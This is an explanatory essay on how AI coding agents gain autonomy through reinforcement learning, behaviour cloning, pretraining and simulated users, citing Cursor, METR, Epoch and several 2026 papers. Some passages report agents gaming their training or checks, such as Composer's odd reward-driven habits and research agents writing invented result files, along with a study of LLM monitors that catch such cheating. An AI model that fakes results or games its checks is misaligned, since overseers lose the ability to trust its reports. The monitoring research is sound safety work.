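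Long tasks can produce more text than the model can take in at once, so Composer periodically summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. Because the final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries, training discourages it from leaving out information that later steps need.

People still had to oversee the rewards. During training, Composer began to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at one point it used none of its tools except the command line. Cursor watches for such behavior and adds rewards to counter it.

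Cursor tests Composer 2 on tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median request is only 390 characters, but the median solution changes 181 lines. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on these tasks, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the open model that Cursor started from. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On a third test, made up of bug reports in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, barely above the 73.0% that Kimi's developers report for their model. The gain was largest on Cursor's own tasks, which are the most like the model's training.

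These figures don't isolate the effect of practice, because Cursor also gave the model additional pretraining on text that was mostly code before the reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge quantities of text, most of it written by people.

### Copying only the work that succeeded

A developer can also use automatic checks to decide which attempts an agent should copy. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, made 3,000 tasks from existing scientific software. The agent sees examples of a program's inputs and outputs and must write a new program that behaves the same way. A checker runs the new program on hidden inputs. In one task, the example is a design for a box 16 millimetres high, and the hidden test requires one 21 millimetres high.

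A large model, Qwen3.8-Max, solved 22.8% of the tasks on its first attempt. The researchers then used behaviour cloning to train a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on different sets of the large model's attempts, keeping the tools and the amount of training text the same each time. The table shows the smaller model's success rates on two versions of Terminal-Bench.

| Attempts that the smaller model copied | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
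|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 0.5% |
| Failed attempts at the new tasks | 46.8% | 1.0% |
| Attempts at conventional command-line tasks | 49.1% | 2.0% |
| Successful attempts at the new tasks | 53.6% | 3.5% |

Training an agent to copy successful attempts raised its score on the older test by 5.6 points, while training it to copy failed ones brought no gain. More records of an agent at work are therefore not enough to improve it, at least when it learns to copy them as if they were correct. But the two sets probably differ in more than correctness. Successful attempts took a median of 58 turns and failed ones 85, so the successes may come from easier tasks.

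Many of the failures would have been hard to notice. In 1,591 of the 2,781 attempts that Li and colleagues examined, the program ran but gave identical outputs for different hidden inputs. A user who saw only one output might have accepted it.

The quality of the checks mattered too. When the researchers built the tasks without comparing outputs, they got 348 more, but 8.0% of the larger set were invalid. A model trained on attempts at that set scored only 48.3% on the older test, although differences in the amount of training text may explain part of the drop.

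### How far agents get alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's abilities by its time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the agent completes in half of its attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the longest horizon in METR's original results doubled every four months. In November 2026, METR added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

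Someone still needs to check the work of an agent that fails half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no horizon for 99% reliability, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It also warns that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

Agents are weaker at tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from having a model create sets of test problems. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on the set that the model created alone, so it was much too easy to be informative. When a person supplied detailed instructions and source material, Opus scored 65.9 on one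 of the resulting sets and 84.4 on another.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work. The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) include graphic design and planning research projects, and Epoch holds models to the standard it expects of its staff. The best models in October averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

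An agent can also pass a check without doing the work, for example by writing a file of invented results. *Aligning Autoresearch* tested whether language models can find such cheating in 169 records of AI research agents, most of which contained cheating that the researchers had inserted. A typical record had 264 commands, one of which was a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the cheating commands on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were cheats. A monitor like this would reduce the need for a human supervisor, but it would miss many cheats.

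### Practice or pretraining?

Agents may have learned to work alone by practising on tasks with checkable outcomes. Alternatively, pretraining on human work may have already given models most of the ability, which practice then brought out.

Cursor's results give some support to the practice explanation. During Composer's training, both its average success rate and its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts rose. If practice only made a model choose solutions it already found occasionally more often, only the average would rise. METR's results also fit the practice explanation, since agents do best where answers can be checked. But people have also published enormous amounts of code, so pretraining could explain the same pattern.

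Other results favour the pretraining explanation. In three of their environments, Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to models that had not first learned from demonstrations there. Training was unstable, and these models ended up worse than any others. Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of additional pretraining on code, then trained each version with the same reinforcement learning. Versions that had become better at predicting code reached higher rewards.

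The effect of practice also depends on how familiar the environment is. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, used reinforcement learning to train small models on puzzles shown as grids of symbols, unlike most pretraining text. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes to marked squares, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 16.3% to 25.6% on single attempts. But the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded fell from 47.3% to 34.0%.

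Training can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while lowering its success rate over several attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of ten puzzles on any attempt. With eight attempts, its chance of solving a given puzzle is $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. If, after training, it always solves three of the puzzles and never solves the other seven, its success rate rises from 20% to 30% on single attempts but falls from 83% to 30% with eight. Chen and colleagues found no such narrowing in ALFWorld and WebShop, which describe situations in ordinary language.

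Two changes repaired much of the damage in Sokoban. Adding a plain description of where everything was raised success to 52.7% on single attempts and 53.9% with eight attempts. This fits the pretraining explanation, because the model could do more once the puzzle looked like familiar text. When the model also learned beforehand to predict the results of its own moves, the figures rose to 59.8% and 69.5%. That gain came from practice without new human data, so practice can supply knowledge that pretraining left out, although here rewards alone were not enough.

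For small models, then, rewards do little without a good starting point. It is less clear how far this holds for the largest models or for other kinds of tasks. Policies for simulated driving have learned by self-play without human driving data, but they receive positions and speeds as numbers and don't have to understand a written request.

To separate the explanations, a developer could pretrain several models of the same size on the same amount of text, but vary how much of it records people carrying out long tasks. The developer would then give every model the same extensive practice, and test each one before, during and after it on long tasks done alone in unfamiliar software. If practice is the main source of autonomy, the models that saw little human work should catch up as practice increases. If pretraining is the main source, they should stay behind, and the other models should solve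 many of the tasks at least once in several hundred attempts before any practice. Cursor's comparison covers a small part of this design, because it varied the additional pretraining but not the practice, and its model had already learned from a great deal of human code. The developer could also measure what logs of supervised assistants add by including them in some of the models' training.

### Agents that work badly with people

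Training an agent on solo tasks can also make it worse at working with a user. *Aligning Autoresearch* compares two ways of training by reinforcement learning. One uses ordinary programming tasks that are fully specified in a single message. The other, AutoInteract, turns the same kind of task into a conversation with a simulated user. The test, SWE-Together, has 109 tasks reconstructed from real coding sessions. In these tasks, a simulated user clarifies requests and objects to mistakes. The table shows success rates for a smaller and a larger version of the model Qwen3.5.

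| Training | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 34.9% |
| Solo tasks | 17.0% | 27.1% |
| AutoInteract | 20.6% | 38.5% |

Solo practice helped the smaller model, which probably still had basic programming to learn, but the larger model got worse. Each model made 218 attempts, two per task. The larger model succeeded on about 17 fewer attempts after solo practice and only eight more with AutoInteract. Chance could easily explain the gain and might explain some of the fall.

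The evidence from competitive programming is clearer. When the problem arrived piece by piece over a conversation, the larger model solved 37.2% of problems without further training, 38.0% after solo practice and 50.6% after AutoInteract. When it received the whole problem at once, all three versions solved about 61%. Solo practice therefore barely improved the model's ability to put together a request from several messages.

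AutoInteract builds its simulated users from SWE-chat, the public logs of coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. One language model plays the user by writing the next message in a real conversation. A second compares that message with what the person actually wrote, and these comparisons are used to improve the instructions for playing a user. AutoInteract also summarizes each person's habits, such as how vague their requests are and how often they push back or change their minds.

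The program then picks a programming task with a known solution and tests. The simulated user, which learned how users behave from people's responses to a supervised assistant, reveals the requirements over several messages. The program keeps a conversation only if the model in training solves the task at most 40% of the time and a stronger model solves it at least 70% of the time. The agent learns from its final answer in the conversation, and the original tests determine the reward.

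For the smaller model, checking answers by running the tests mattered more than the logs. Its average score over three benchmarks was 34.0. The score fell to 32.0 when one generic user replaced the users built from logs, to 28.2 when the conversations were removed, and to 25.0 when a language model checked answers instead of the tests. On SWE-Together, users had to correct the larger model more after AutoInteract training than before.

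An unrealistic simulated user can make an agent look better than it is. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but in 82.4–84.4% when three leading language models played the customer. These models were trained to be helpful assistants, so they are unusually clear and cooperative as customers. Two small models didn't have this problem but made the task harder than real customers did, lowering the agent's success rate by about 15 percentage points.

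Phan and colleagues therefore trained a model specifically to simulate users. They first trained it to predict people's messages in real conversations. They then trained it on conversations in which people had also reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply, information missing from ordinary logs. Finally, they trained it to reproduce 13 awkward habits found in those conversations, such as judging the work by criteria the user never mentioned or not answering a clarifying question.

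Agents that practised with this simulated user averaged 29.5 points across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents that practised with GPT-5.5 as the user. They did better with all nine simulated users that Phan and colleagues used for testing, none of which had been used in training. The researchers raised the average to 31.1 by having another model turn the simulated user's private thoughts into advice during training. They did not test the trained agents with real people.
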